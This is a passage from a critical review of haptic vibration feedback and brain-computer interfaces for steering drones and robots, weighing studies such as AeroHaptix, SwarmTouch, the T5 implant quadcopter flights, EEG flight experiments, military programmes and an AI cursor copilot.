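An operator flying a drone out of sight usually sees only what its camera faces, so the drone can hit something off screen when it moves sideways or upwards. A force on the stick can warn the operator, but it also moves the hand, which changes the command. A vibration on the chest or back gives the warning without interfering with the controls. The Cranfield vest gave such warnings to people who were only monitoring, whereas the operators in this section were also steering.

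### Turning obstacles into vibrations

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AeroHaptix*, describe a compression shirt with 32 small vibrating units that show a drone pilot where obstacles are. The system weighs 1.5 kilograms, costs about 800 US dollars in parts and takes about half an hour to fit. Vibrations start 23 milliseconds after the pilot's input, a delay too short for people to notice.

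The researchers first measured which direction people associate with a vibration at each point on the body. Ten people wore 46 evenly spaced vibrating units and a virtual reality headset, and pointed to where each vibration seemed to come from. The researchers used the 2,300 answers to train a small neural network to convert a direction into a place on the body. They then chose 32 directions, eight around the body at each of four heights, and moved the units to the places the network gave.

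People's answers for the same unit had standard deviations of about 10 degrees vertically and 30 degrees horizontally. The eight directions around the body are only 45 degrees apart, so a pilot will sometimes mistake one for the next. Huang and colleagues write that the new layout eliminated biases in perception, but they report no second pointing test to confirm it. No vibration on the upper body felt as if it came from far below, so they used the lower back to signal obstacles in that direction.

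Software decides which unit vibrates and how strongly. For each obstacle, it calculates h, the distance the drone has to spare beyond a minimum safe distance. It treats the pilot's command as an acceleration, which is safe if

h″ + k₁ · h + k₂ · h′ ≥ 0

Here h′ is how fast the spare distance is changing, h″ is how fast that rate is changing, and k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that set how conservative the rule is. If a command breaks the rule, the software finds the nearest command that satisfies it. The unit that best matches the obstacle's direction then vibrates, with a strength proportional to the difference between the two commands.

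Suppose k₁ is 1, k₂ is 2, and the drone is flying toward a wall at 3 metres per second with 4 metres to spare. The pilot has to brake by at least 2 metres per second squared. A pilot who accelerates toward the wall by 1 is 3 short of the required braking and feels a strong vibration. One who brakes by 1 feels a third of that, and one who brakes by 2 feels nothing. A pilot whose drone is hovering half a metre outside the safe distance also feels nothing. The vibration therefore warns of dangerous commands but doesn't alert the pilot to nearby obstacles that the drone isn't approaching.

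The software already calculates a safe command, so it could carry out that command itself instead of warning the pilot. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier systems that overrode the pilot eliminated collisions, but people felt less in control and accepted the systems less readily. Their own experiment did not include an override, so it cannot show how many more collisions an override would prevent than a warning.

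### Flying through tunnels

Twelve people with an average age of 24, seven of whom had flown drones before, steered a simulated drone through 50-metre tunnels with 15 obstacles each. The drone had only a forward-facing camera, and participants flew it forwards, sideways and straight up. They flew it with a game controller alone, with the controller and the vibrating shirt, and with a joystick that pushed against the hand.

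Participants had significantly fewer collisions when they received feedback from either the shirt or the joystick than when they received none (p < 0.05), although the text does not give the size of the reduction. The shirt and the joystick did not differ significantly. Participants had three times as many collisions when flying sideways or upwards as when flying forwards. The experiment did not find that the effect of feedback depended on direction (p = 0.168), although the shirt should help most when flying sideways or upwards, where the camera shows least. Twelve people are probably too few to detect such a difference.

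The participants struggled to understand the joystick's pushes and often pushed back, which made the drone swing from side to side. They found the shirt's feedback more helpful and reported less effort with it than with the joystick. The controls may partly explain this difference, because the joystick replaced a familiar game controller and ran an older version of the software that could push in only one direction at a time.

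The shirt did not significantly change workload compared with no feedback. Huang and colleagues conclude that vibration imposed no extra workload, but with twelve people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase. They note that each condition involved only about a minute of flying, too short to produce the workload of a real mission. In an earlier version of the paper, they had reported from the same experiment that the shirt lowered workload and gave pilots more control than the joystick, while slightly raising mental workload. For the revised version, they analysed the ratings with different statistical tests and no longer accepted either hypothesis.

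The researchers measured situation awareness with an adapted version of SAGAT that asked participants only which obstacles they had perceived. Participants reported feeling more obstacles through the shirt than through the joystick. This was close to inevitable, since the shirt could signal several obstacles at once and the joystick could signal only one direction.

Other evidence on obstacle warnings is mixed. *Hand-worn Haptic Interface for Drone Teleoperation* (Macchini, Havy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that lets people steer a drone by moving their hand. Vibration on the hand more than halved the number of collisions, and the researchers also found convincing improvements with a real drone in a room with camera tracking. A student thesis at the University of Twente, *Design and characterization of a vibrotactile haptic feedback system for drone operators*, tested a vibrating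 vest in simulation. Most users preferred flying with it and felt they understood the drone better, but the improvement in performance was not statistically significant.

A drone outdoors has to estimate its own position and the positions of obstacles. Huang and colleagues note that their simulation left out errors in these estimates and communication delays, among other things. If a drone is a metre from its estimated position, a vibration may come too late or from the wrong side.

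### Driving a robot while doing something else

Corujeira, Silva and Ventura (2017), in *Effects of Haptic Feedback in Dual-Task Teleoperation of a Mobile Robot*, tested obstacle vibration on people who also had a second task, as someone searching for victims or defusing a bomb by robot would, whereas the pilots in the tunnels could give the drone their full attention. Twenty people drove a simulated ground robot along a winding 132-metre route while answering aptitude questions on paper beside the screen. Ten of them used a game controller that vibrated when the robot was within 1.5 metres of a wall, and more strongly within half a metre. The controller vibrated on the left or right to match the side the wall was on, and on both sides if the wall was in front or behind.

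| | With vibration | Without vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 3 minutes 38 seconds less on average | – |
| Median number of collisions | 5.5 | 15 |
| Duration of collisions | Shorter (p = 0.0016) | – |

The difference in time was significant, though its confidence interval ran from 24 seconds to almost 7 minutes. The route would have taken 44 seconds at the robot's top speed, so the group without vibration must have spent most of its time moving slowly or not at all. The software limited the robot's speed near walls for both groups, so vibration may have saved time by helping people stay in the middle of the corridor. The median number of collisions was almost three times as high without vibration, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.099).

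The result for collision duration is weak. Corujeira and colleagues removed unusually long collisions, which they say happened when people had lost track of the robot completely or had not noticed they were touching a wall. These cases matter most for safety. The cutoff also differed between groups, at 13.8 seconds with vibration and 29.6 seconds without it, so a 20-second collision would be counted for the group without vibration but excluded for the other. The test treated all 199 remaining collisions as independent, although they came from only 20 people.

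Vibration did not noticeably change how aware participants felt. Everyone in both groups reported little or no awareness of collisions behind the robot, which is understandable for the vibration group because the controller vibrated the same way for a wall in front as for one behind. The researchers could not compare scores on the aptitude questions because people who took longer to drive the route also had longer to answer, so the vibration group may have driven better by paying less attention to the questions.

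### Wearable controllers and a shared view of the scene

AeroHaptix adds feedback to an ordinary controller, while Yiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine sensing and touch feedback in a system worn on the skin (*Skin-interfaced multimodal sensing and tactile feedback system as enhanced human-machine interface*, Science Advances). This "closed-loop" system passes information in both directions between the operator and the drone. It could be much less cumbersome than a shirt that takes half an hour to fit. But where the same part of the body gives commands and receives feedback, designers have to check that vibrations do not disturb the movement the sensors are reading, which is a smaller version of the problem with the joystick.

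Touch can also convey what a drone's software has perceived. Wu and colleagues (2025) worked on this in *Enhancing human-AI perceptual alignment through a visual-haptic feedback system for autonomous drones*, which Wang and colleagues cite in the Cranfield paper. Perceptual alignment means that the operator and the drone's AI interpret a scene the same way. For example, a drone looking for a landing place might mistake a weed-covered pond for grass. An operator told only that the drone has found a site may approve it, but one told that the drone has classified the surface as grass has a chance to object.

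Agreement between operator and drone is a poor test of such a system, because the two also agree when the operator accepts the drone's mistake. A better experiment would include scenes that the drone misinterprets and count how often the operator corrects the drone.

### Feeling the state of a group

An operator steering several drones also needs information that no single drone's camera provides. The spread of the group determines whether it fits through a gap, and its centre gives its overall position. If the drones rely on one another for communication or positioning, the operator also has to know whether they are still in contact.

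In *SwarmTouch*, Tsykunov, Agishev and colleagues (2019) used a vibrating glove to convey the shape of a drone formation to the operator. Four small drones flew in a diamond and followed the operator's hand, with simulated springs and dampers linking them to the hand and to one another. The software applied a force to each link of 7 newtons for every metre per second of hand speed. The links had a stiffness of 21 newtons per metre, so a steady hand speed of 0.6 metres per second would shift a drone by 0.2 metres relative to its neighbour. The software capped the shift at 0.25 metres, half the normal distance between drones.

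A glove vibrated in patterns on the operator's fingertips to show whether the formation had stretched, contracted or shifted, and whether the gaps between drones were growing or shrinking. The researchers chose to signal these changes because they are hard to judge by eye. They report that people recognised some of the patterns at high rates and that operators could guide the formation past obstacles by touch alone. The flights took place in a room with a motion-capture system that tracked the hand and every drone, so the glove never had to convey uncertain information.

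*Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* reports a more recent simulation in which people flew a swarm through a slalom in clear and poor visibility, with and without vibrating vests and sleeves. The vibrations helped them keep the swarm in formation but helped only modestly in locating the gates. Obstacle avoidance depended mainly on visibility.

### Feeling whether a group is about to break up

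In *SwarmTouch*, the drones followed a fixed pattern. In Bernard's doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes, *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), simulated drones chose their own positions as long as the group stayed connected. Two drones are linked if they are close enough and at least one has the other in its camera's view. The software measures how well connected the group is by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links. If all links have full strength, λ₂ is 4 for four drones that are all linked to one another and 0.59 for four drones in a chain. It falls to 0 if any drone loses its last link. The software pushes each drone in the direction that raises λ₂, and pushes harder as λ₂ falls.

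Twenty people steered the group of drones with a handle that could exert forces and torques. Without haptic feedback, the software added its push to the drones' movement. With haptic feedback, the operator felt the push through the handle, and the operator's command had more influence on the drones' movement. Each participant did the following tasks with and without feedback.

| What the operator steered | Task | Result with haptic feedback |
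|---|---|---|
| One drone, with the others following | Reach six targets with the right drone | Faster (p < 0.001) and rated more effective (p = 0.030) |
| A virtual point that pulled selected drones towards it | Bring the right pair of drones to each target | Rated more effective (p = 0.042), with no significant difference in time |
| The whole group, which could move, turn and expand | Uncover as much of a map as possible | More of the map uncovered (p = 0.036) and rated more intuitive (p = 0.012) |

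Bernard made nine comparisons, three for each task, and five were significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Because making more comparisons makes a chance finding more likely, a strict correction divides the threshold by nine, to about 0.006. Only the faster time with a single drone remains significant after this correction.

Bernard writes that the faster times probably came from another difference between the conditions. With feedback, the drone followed only the operator, but without it, the drone also followed the software's push. A third condition, in which the drone followed only the operator and the handle gave no feedback, would have shown whether touch contributed anything.

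An operator with more freedom can also pull the group apart more easily. Bernard reports completion times, the area uncovered and ratings, but does not compare how close the group came to losing contact when operators had feedback and when they did not. This matters because the software cannot reconnect a group that has split. Bernard also concludes that haptic feedback reduces cognitive load, although the questionnaires covered only effectiveness and intuitiveness.

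Tsykunov and colleagues describe an earlier wearable device by Aggravi and colleagues for the operator of ten simulated drones. The device indicated directions and squeezed the wearer to convey how well connected the drones were. It improved almost every measure in that experiment.

### How far the wider evidence applies

In *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback*, Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo (2026) review 63 sources on touch between people and robots and rate the evidence as most mature for remote control. The most widely cited estimate is from an older meta-analysis by Nitsch and Färber, in which haptic feedback improved task performance by 0.96 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.71 to 1.21). If scores were normally distributed, the average person with haptic feedback would do better than about 83 per cent of people without it.

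The results varied widely, however. About two thirds of the variation reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 66.6 per cent), and Jafari and colleagues caution against applying the average to every task. The average is a doubtful guide for drones because much of the research on remote control concerns surgery and handling hazardous objects, where the operator can feel the instrument touch something. A drone in free flight touches nothing, so software has to create the sensation, and its usefulness depends on how the designer encodes information as touch. Jafari and colleagues also focus on force feedback and discuss vibration mainly as a complement to it.

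They call the evidence on robots that act as teammates "emerging". They found no mature standards for cues that an AI system adjusts by itself or uses to convey its intentions and confidence. Experts they consulted informally wanted such cues to be easy to understand and not coercive, so that people do not become confused about what the robot is doing. The experts also wanted benchmarks that report task performance, forces and human factors together. Bernard recorded forces and completion times but not workload, while Huang and colleagues measured workload and collisions in flights too short for pilots to tire of the vibrations.

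## Flying aircraft with brain signals

With a brain-computer interface (BCI), pilots don't need to steer with their hands, as they still do when wearing a vibrating shirt or glove. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes how one paralysed man flew a simulated quadcopter, a four-rotor drone, by trying to move his fingers.

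The man, known as T5, was 69 and could make only small twitches with his arms and legs because of a spinal cord injury. In 2016, surgeons placed two 96-electrode arrays in the part of his brain that controls the right hand, and he flew using the same implants about seven years later. Before joining the trial, T5 had named flying a quadcopter as one of his most important personal goals, which probably made him more patient than most users would be.

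### From attempted finger movements to flight

When T5 tried to move his fingers, software moved the fingers of a hand on a screen, and the positions of those virtual fingers set the drone's speed.

| Finger group | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Thumb, in two directions | Flight forwards or backwards, and left or right |
| Index and middle fingers together | Climb or descent |
| Ring and little fingers together | Turning left or right |

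Each electrode picks up the electrical activity of nearby nerve cells. Every 50 milliseconds, software measures the strength of that activity in a frequency band where the cells closest to the electrode dominate. It feeds the latest three measurements from all 192 electrodes, 576 numbers in total, into a small neural network. The network returns four numbers, which are its estimates of how fast T5 is trying to move his fingers in each direction. The software then updates each finger on the screen:

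new position = old position + decoded velocity × time step

The drone's speed is proportional to the finger's position. Suppose 0 is the thumb's neutral position, 1 is fully bent, and the network outputs a thumb velocity of 0.5 per second. After one second, the thumb is half bent and the drone flies at half its top speed in the corresponding direction. If T5 then stops trying to move, the thumb stays half bent and the drone keeps flying until he brings the thumb back to neutral.

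Decoding errors therefore have lasting effects. If noise in the signal moves a finger away from neutral, the drone drifts until T5 corrects the finger. The researchers reduced this drift by having the software gently pull a finger back to neutral whenever it was no more than 10 per cent of its range away.

To train the network, the researchers showed T5 a virtual hand moving by itself and asked him to try to move his own fingers along with it. He then controlled the hand himself, steering its fingers to targets, while the software refined the network. The researchers assumed that he always meant to move towards the target, so whenever the network had moved a finger the wrong way, the software reversed that velocity before using it as a training example. This method requires a known target, which free flight does not provide, so T5 had to go back to the finger task whenever the network needed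 more training.

### Finger targets and rings

In each trial of the finger task, two of the three finger groups got a new target, and T5 had to hold all three groups in place for half a second. He averaged 64 targets a minute over 524 trials. In the last four blocks, when he was used to the task, he reached 76 a minute and completed every trial. With a simpler decoder with only two controls, he averaged 88 a minute.

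Each trial had two targets, so 76 targets a minute means 38 trials, or one every 1.58 seconds. T5 averaged only 0.38 seconds between first reaching the targets and finishing the trial, so the 1.58 seconds must exclude the half-second hold. Including the hold, the rate would be about 58 targets a minute.

The obstacle course was a virtual basketball court with two large rings. T5 had to fly forwards through both rings, turn round and come back, fly figures of eight around them, pass through them sideways and go backwards over the top. A green line showed the route. He completed the course 12 times in one day, in an average of 222 seconds (standard deviation 45 seconds), and missed 2 of 168 rings. The researchers asked him to be fast and accurate and gave him as many attempts as he liked, but did not penalise him for hitting a ring or leaving the route. A count of collisions would have been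 more informative about safety.

On another day, single rings appeared at random positions and angles, and T5 had 20 seconds to reach each one. He flew through 28 in 10 minutes. Willsey and colleagues report only the successes. If a new ring appeared as soon as he passed the last one or ran out of time, he must have missed at least two, because 28 rings at 20 seconds each take only 9 minutes 20 seconds. If he also averaged 15 seconds per successful ring, he missed nine.

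T5 said that when he tried to move his little finger, the other fingers sometimes moved with it, so the drone went down and to the left when he wanted it to go only left.

### The comparison with scalp EEG

Willsey and colleagues write that T5's peak performance was more than six times better than earlier flight with EEG. *Quadcopter control in three-dimensional space using a noninvasive motor imagery-based brain-computer interface* (Lafleur, Cassady and colleagues, 2013) reports those earlier flights, which used a real drone in a gymnasium. Two years before, the same laboratory had trained three people to fly a simulated helicopter with EEG, as described in *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* (Doud, Lucas and colleagues, 2011).

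In an experiment at the University of Minnesota, five people flew a drone while wearing caps with 64 electrodes. They imagined using the right hand to turn right, the left hand to turn left and both hands to climb, and they rested to descend. The drone flew forwards by itself at a preset speed. The pilots faced away from it, watched the picture from its camera on a screen and tried to fly it through two foam rings hanging from the ceiling (University of Minnesota, 2013). *Helicopter takes to the skies with the power of thought* (IOP Publishing, 2013) reports that the researchers counted passes through the rings, collisions with them and flights outside the boundary. The best pilot reached 90.5 per cent of the valid targets.

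Willsey and colleagues give the EEG result as 3.1 rings in 4 minutes, compared with 12.0 rings for able-bodied people who flew with a keyboard. The table shows these results and T5's in rings per minute.

| Pilot and course | Rings | Time | Rings per minute | Compared with EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, real drone | 3.1 | 4 min | 0.78 | 1 |
| Keyboard, real drone | 12.0 | 4 min | 3.0 | 3.9 times |
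| Implant, peak on the fixed course | 18 | Under 3 min | Over 6.0 | Over 7.7 times |
| Implant, average on the fixed course | 13.8 | 3.7 min | 3.7 | 4.8 times |
| Implant, random rings | 28 | 10 min | 2.8 | 3.6 times |

T5's peak of 18 rings includes some that he flew around rather than through. The 12 runs had 168 rings to fly through, or 14 per run. Fourteen rings in 3 minutes is 4.7 a minute, or 6.0 times the EEG rate, so the sixfold gain roughly holds when only rings flown through are counted. But this compares T5's best performance with the EEG pilots' average. His own average was 4.8 times the EEG rate on the fixed course and 3.6 times on the random rings, where he could not learn the route.

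Even these smaller ratios reflect differences other than the implant. The EEG pilots' drone averaged 0.69 metres per second in a straight line, so it could cover only about 166 metres in 4 minutes. T5's simulated drone could fly at up to 10 metres per second, which let it reach more rings. T5 also saw his drone in the centre of the screen, whereas the EEG pilots had only the view from the drone's camera. However, T5 had to manage four controls, while the EEG pilots had two.

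The safest comparison is between the EEG and keyboard pilots, who flew the same drone in the same experiment. The EEG pilots passed through 26 per cent as many rings as the keyboard pilots. Nobody flew T5's courses with a keyboard or game controller, so there is no such comparison for him. The courses in the two studies were too different to make much of the similarity between his 2.8 random rings a minute and the keyboard pilots' 3.0. Willsey and colleagues suspect that able-bodied people flying with one hand might also have found the random rings hard.

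Kryger and colleagues had earlier connected an implant to a flight simulator. Their participant controlled two directions of movement at constant thrust and flew through 10 of 11 rings, but the rings were close together along a nearly straight path. Willsey and colleagues add that, judging from the videos, the flight could have been steadier. The success rate was similar to T5's, but the course was much easier.

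More electrodes would probably help. In T5's data, the ratio of signal to noise in the decoded movements grew with the number of electrodes N roughly as

signal-to-noise ratio = B × N^m

where B is a constant and m lies between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the task. Doubling the number of electrodes would raise the ratio by 27 to 35 per cent, and doubling the ratio would take five to eight times as many electrodes. The researchers saw no levelling off at 192 electrodes, but the formula may not hold far beyond that number.

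### What T5's flights did not test

T5 flew only in a simulator, which modelled the physics of a quadcopter. A real pilot also has to deal with gusts of wind, delays in the video link and the consequences of a crash. Lafleur and colleagues flew a physical drone, but indoors and slowly.

The software did not fly any part of T5's course, so α in the weighted sum was 0, apart from the gentle pull on fingers near neutral. The results therefore reflect T5's own steering, but they have little bearing on supervisory control because he never had to monitor automation or take over from it.

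Willsey and colleagues did not measure situation awareness or workload either. T5 said that at first he had to look at the picture of the virtual fingers a couple of times a second, and after practice once every few seconds. A pilot can feel the position of a joystick, but T5 had to take his attention off the drone to check the fingers by eye. A vibration that indicated each finger's position might reduce this distraction, at least for users who still have feeling somewhere on their skin.

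T5 compared flying to cycling to work while thinking about the day ahead. If control becomes that automatic, a BCI pilot might have attention left for other tasks, but the researchers never gave T5 a second task. He did not ask to end any of the nine sessions early. Each lasted two to five hours, including breaks.

### Keeping the decoder working

The signals an implant records change over time, so a decoder that does not adapt gets worse. Willsey and colleagues tested this by keeping the four-control decoder unchanged while T5 continued the finger task until he could no longer complete it reliably. This took 20 minutes on one day and 53 on another. Retraining the decoder restored his performance on the first day.

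Training took up a large part of each flying day. On the day of the obstacle course, T5 trained for about 39 minutes, about 10 following the virtual hand and 29 controlling it, and completed 44 minutes of runs. On the day of the random rings, T5 trained for about 30 minutes before a 10-minute test. A pilot who loses control of a real drone after 20 minutes may have to land it before retraining.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that engineers can largely overcome this problem, though its participant used his implant for speech and a computer cursor, not for flight. He was a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and had 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. He used the system at home on 444 of 653 days, for more than 3,800 hours, with no researchers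 present. His care partners connected the equipment each day, which took about 20 minutes, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

Software recalibrated the speech decoder in the background while he used it. The cursor decoder, which is closer to what a pilot needs, required a daily calibration of a few minutes or less. He used it for about two hours a day on average. Its speed in formal tests was 2.9 bits per second, slightly higher than the 2.6 that Willsey and colleagues calculated for T5's finger control, although the tasks were different.

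Tests can overstate a decoder's accuracy in daily use. When the man spoke words shown to him on a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of them right. In daily use, he rated 53 per cent of sentences as completely correct at once and corrected another 13 per cent. He rated 26 per cent as mostly correct and 8 per cent as wrong.

These sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, about 90 per cent of the sentences would have been completely correct. The observed figure was 53 per cent, which on the same assumption implies that about 94 per cent of words were right. Part of the gap arises because the daily figures include earlier, less accurate versions of the decoder, and because the man had switched to silent speech, which was faster but less accurate (96.5 per cent in the tests). He also chose his own topics and sometimes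 ran several sentences together.

Errors matter more in flight than in conversation, because a speaker can correct a wrong word before or after the listener reads it, while a drone that receives a wrong command starts to carry it out. The equipment is also unsuitable for most operators, since wires run through the man's skin to research computers on a cart. But the study shows that one person can depend on a BCI all day, on most days, which no experiment lasting a few sessions could establish.

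### Several drones and shared decisions

EEG pilots have fewer and slower commands than T5 had, and designers have tried several ways to compensate. Duan, Xie and colleagues (*Quadcopter Flight Control Using a Non-invasive Multi-Modal Brain Computer Interface*, 2019) combined two kinds of brain signal to fly a real quadcopter. Pilots imagined hand movements to fly forwards to the left or right, and looked at flickering lights to climb or descend. They blinked to switch between the two modes while the drone hovered. The combination gives more commands, but unlike T5, a pilot cannot turn and climb at the same time.

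Panagiotis Artemiadis and colleagues at Arizona State University combined EEG with a joystick. *Mobility Engineering*'s "Drone Control" describes a 2016 test in which one operator guided three drones through a narrow loop. The operator thought about shrinking or expanding the group, and software converted the brain signal into a change in the drones' spacing. The joystick presumably steered the group. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that the EEG cap had 128 electrodes and that commands reached the robots by Bluetooth.

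The division of labour makes sense because EEG supplies a single value slowly and the hand controls the rest. The vibrating glove in *SwarmTouch* also conveyed spacing by touch, so a designer could combine the two, letting operators set the spacing with brain signals and feel the result at their fingertips. But an operator who already holds a joystick could change the spacing with a thumbwheel. To justify the EEG cap, an experiment would have to show that operators do better with it than with a thumbwheel, or that their fingers are too busy to use one. Mobility Engineering's account includes neither such a comparison nor a success rate.

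Software could also correct the operator, as in shared autonomy. *Brain-Computer Interface for Shared Controls of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) proposes a platform that merges the decisions of the human and the machine in real time. It argues that in most existing BCIs, the two either work at different levels of control or take turns. In the proposed platform, brain signals would indicate both the movement the operator intends and the operator's "affection", apparently meaning emotional state. The software would weight the operator's decisions according to the second measure.

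Giving the software more control when the operator is agitated carries a risk. Suppose the operator commands 4 metres per second to the right and the software commands 1 to the left. If α, the software's weight, is 0.3, the drone moves right at 2.5 metres per second. If the software detects agitation and raises α to 0.8, the two commands cancel and the drone stops moving sideways. This would be sensible if the operator were panicking for no reason. But the operator may be agitated because they have seen a power line that the software has missed, and the platform would then take control away when they most need it. The abstract reports no flights, so it is unknown whether the software could tell these cases apart.

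### Military programmes

Armed forces want BCIs for healthy operators whose hands are busy. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes military use of this technology as at an early stage of development and deployment.

DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, has funded work on both implants and devices that need no surgery. Tucker (2018), in *It's Now Possible To Telepathically Communicate with a Drone Swarm*, reports that a paralysed woman steered a simulated F-35 fighter with an implant in 2015, and that DARPA officials announced in 2018 that a user could steer several simulated jets at once. According to AVweb's *Brain Waves Control Drones, With DARPA Tech*, the user could also receive information about the surroundings from the aircraft through the implant. The implant would then play a similar role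 to the vibrating vest, but without using the skin.

In 2018, DARPA also launched the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme. ASIS International reports that in May 2019 DARPA funded six teams exploring ways to read signals from the brain and send signals back, using light and sound among other methods. Al Emondi, a DARPA programme manager, named controlling drones as one possible use. Battelle's *Mind-Controlled Drones and Robots* (2021) describes the hope that troops could communicate with machines faster than by voice or keyboard. The published EEG flights fall well short of these aims, as pilots did far worse than with a keyboard.

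Israel's defence ministry has a similar goal. The Jerusalem Post quotes Alona Barnea, who heads the ministry's neurotechnology department, as saying on 10 February 2026, "We are working on using the brain to communicate with drones." In an interview in Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes*, Barnea argued that commanders should not have to take their hands off a weapon to control a drone, and mentioned simple commands such as left, right and forward. Barnea called the research high-risk, expected many failures, and gave no results for drone control.

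The Jerusalem Post's opinion columnist makes a much stronger claim than Barnea, writing that brain signals will cut reaction times from seconds to milliseconds by bypassing the motor cortex. Barnea described the opposite approach, in which people learn to produce commands with the motor cortex. Even with electrodes in his motor cortex, T5 took 1.2 seconds on average in his best blocks to bring the virtual fingers to their targets, and the decoder's processing window accounted for only 0.15 seconds of that.

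Barnea also raised a problem with the vibrating alerts that earlier projects had focused on. Soldiers in combat may have so much adrenaline that they do not feel a bullet wound, let alone a light vibration. None of the vibration experiments with drivers and drone pilots tested people under similar stress.

### Commercial demonstrations

Cerebionics, a start-up founded by the Norwegian engineer Agnessa Pedersen, is building a portable EEG system for controlling drones, ground vehicles and other machines. Pedersen told Tech.eu that months of testing with users in Ukraine had helped refine it. The system recognises broad commands, including movement in different directions, but does not try to decode fine movements. Pedersen wants to add more commands. Calibration took about an hour in an optimistic case, and Pedersen gave no accuracy figures.

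The software does nothing when its confidence that the user meant to give a command is too low. This is a good rule for starting an action but a poor one for stopping. Pedersen lists "abort" among the commands an operator might send. If the software detects an abort command with too little confidence to act on it, the drone continues the task the operator wanted to stop. A safer design would require high confidence to start a risky action and much less to stop one, though this would cause some unnecessary stops.

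NeuroDoctrine, a start-up founded in 2026, flew three small commercial drones in Manchester that September. According to Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026), the pilot stood with hands in pockets and wore a headband with dry sensors at the back of the head, over the part of the brain that processes vision. The pilot had no screen. NeuroDoctrine has not disclosed whether it uses flickering lights, so it is unclear what the headband detected.

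Rowe's *Drone control by thought at 3CDSE* describes an earlier on-stage demonstration by Ultra Electronics, in which a conference chair who had never used the system made a drone take off, land and rotate by staring at symbols on a screen. Calibration graded users, and anyone with the lowest grade could not use the system. Zied Tayeb, the founder of NeuroDoctrine, says calibration takes about six hours for each new operator. If some people cannot use the headband even after that, an employer would have to test operators before assigning them.

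On its website, NeuroDoctrine claims 98 per cent accuracy, a delay of less than 300 milliseconds and more than 500 machines per operator. As Nexithon Technologies points out, the company has published no test data for these figures. It gives no sample size or list of commands, and there is no independent trial.

Even if the accuracy figure is right, an operator who gave 50 commands would have only a 36 per cent chance that the system decoded all of them correctly. Accuracy is also usually measured while the person is trying to give a command, but a drone pilot spends most of the time not giving one. If the software checked for a command once a second and wrongly detected one 0.1 per cent of the time, it would issue between three and four unintended commands an hour. These would be a nuisance on a drone that carries a camera, but on an armed drone they could be fatal and would raise the question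 of who was responsible.

The figure of 500 machines per operator depends more on the drones than on the headband. NeuroDoctrine's operator triggers a preprogrammed task that the drones carry out by themselves, so a push-button could start 500 drones in the same way. Supervisory control would also require one person to follow what 500 drones were doing and stop the right one in time, and a flight of three drones over a courtyard provides almost no evidence about whether that is possible.

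## Brain-controlled robots with AI assistance

T5 steered his simulated drone through an implant, with almost no help from software. EEG gives a much weaker signal than an implant, so EEG-controlled robots usually need shared autonomy. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built an AI "copilot" for a computer cursor and a robot arm. Researchers at Araya, a company in Tokyo, compared three levels of robot autonomy in a simulated kitchen.

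### Turning EEG into movement

Lee, Lee and colleagues describe the UCLA system in a preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2024), whose final version appeared as *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Four people completed the experiments. Three were healthy, and one was a man whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury at chest level, which leaves the arms working.

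The healthy participants moved a cursor left, right, up or down by moving their left hand, right hand, both hands or feet. Because they actually made these movements, their results are a poor guide to how well the system would work for people who can only attempt or imagine them. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs to send the cursor left, right or up, and kept still to send it down, so he had no separate action for "stop".

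Twenty times a second, the software feeds the last second of EEG from a 64-electrode cap into a neural network, which the researchers trained to tell the four actions apart. The network's output is jumpy because EEG is noisy, so a Kalman filter smooths it. This is a standard method for tracking something that changes over time, such as an aircraft on radar, by combining a prediction with each new measurement:

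new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple form, K is a number between 0 and 1, called the gain. The filter calculates it from how noisy the measurements are and how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the filter predicts that the cursor will move right at 3 centimetres per second, but the latest EEG suggests 1 centimetre per second to the left. If K is 0.25, the new estimate is 3 + 0.25 × (−1 − 3) = 2 centimetres per second to the right. One odd reading slows the cursor, but it would take several in a row to reverse it. A lower gain makes the cursor move more smoothly but respond more slowly to a real change of direction.

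The UCLA filter estimates four speeds at once, one for each direction, using the values in the network's last internal layer as its measurement. EEG drifts from day to day, so the researchers updated the filter as people used it, while keeping the network fixed. Like Willsey and colleagues in their work with T5, they assumed that the user always means to move towards the target. The healthy participants kept the same network for all five sessions, but the paralysed man needed a new one for two of his five. On another day, when he had strong phantom pain, the researchers could not train a good decoder and excluded the session.

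EEG caps also pick up eye movements. A person who wants the cursor to go left normally looks left, so a network could learn to rely on eye movements while appearing to decode brain activity. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues trained the network on a task in which an instruction such as "left leg" could appear at any of eight places on the screen. They then tried to predict the instruction's position from the network's internal numbers and were right 8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing (12.5 per cent).

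The researchers also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but could not decode their attempted leg movements well. They did not look for other actions that might have worked, and did not continue testing either person. The results therefore apply to people whose signals the decoder can already read.

### A copilot for the cursor

The cursor task had eight targets in a circle around a ninth in the centre. Each target was 2.3 centimetres wide, and the outer ones were 8.2 centimetres from the centre. Participants had 24 seconds to bring the cursor to the highlighted target and hold it there for half a second.

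The copilot is a second neural network. Its inputs are the cursor's position and the velocity from the Kalman filter, and it keeps a memory of the movement so far. It receives neither the EEG nor any information about which target is highlighted. At each step it gives every target a "charge" between 0 and 1, which is higher for targets the user seems to be aiming at. Each target then pulls on the cursor in proportion to its charge, and the pulls add up to the copilot's velocity. The cursor moves according to

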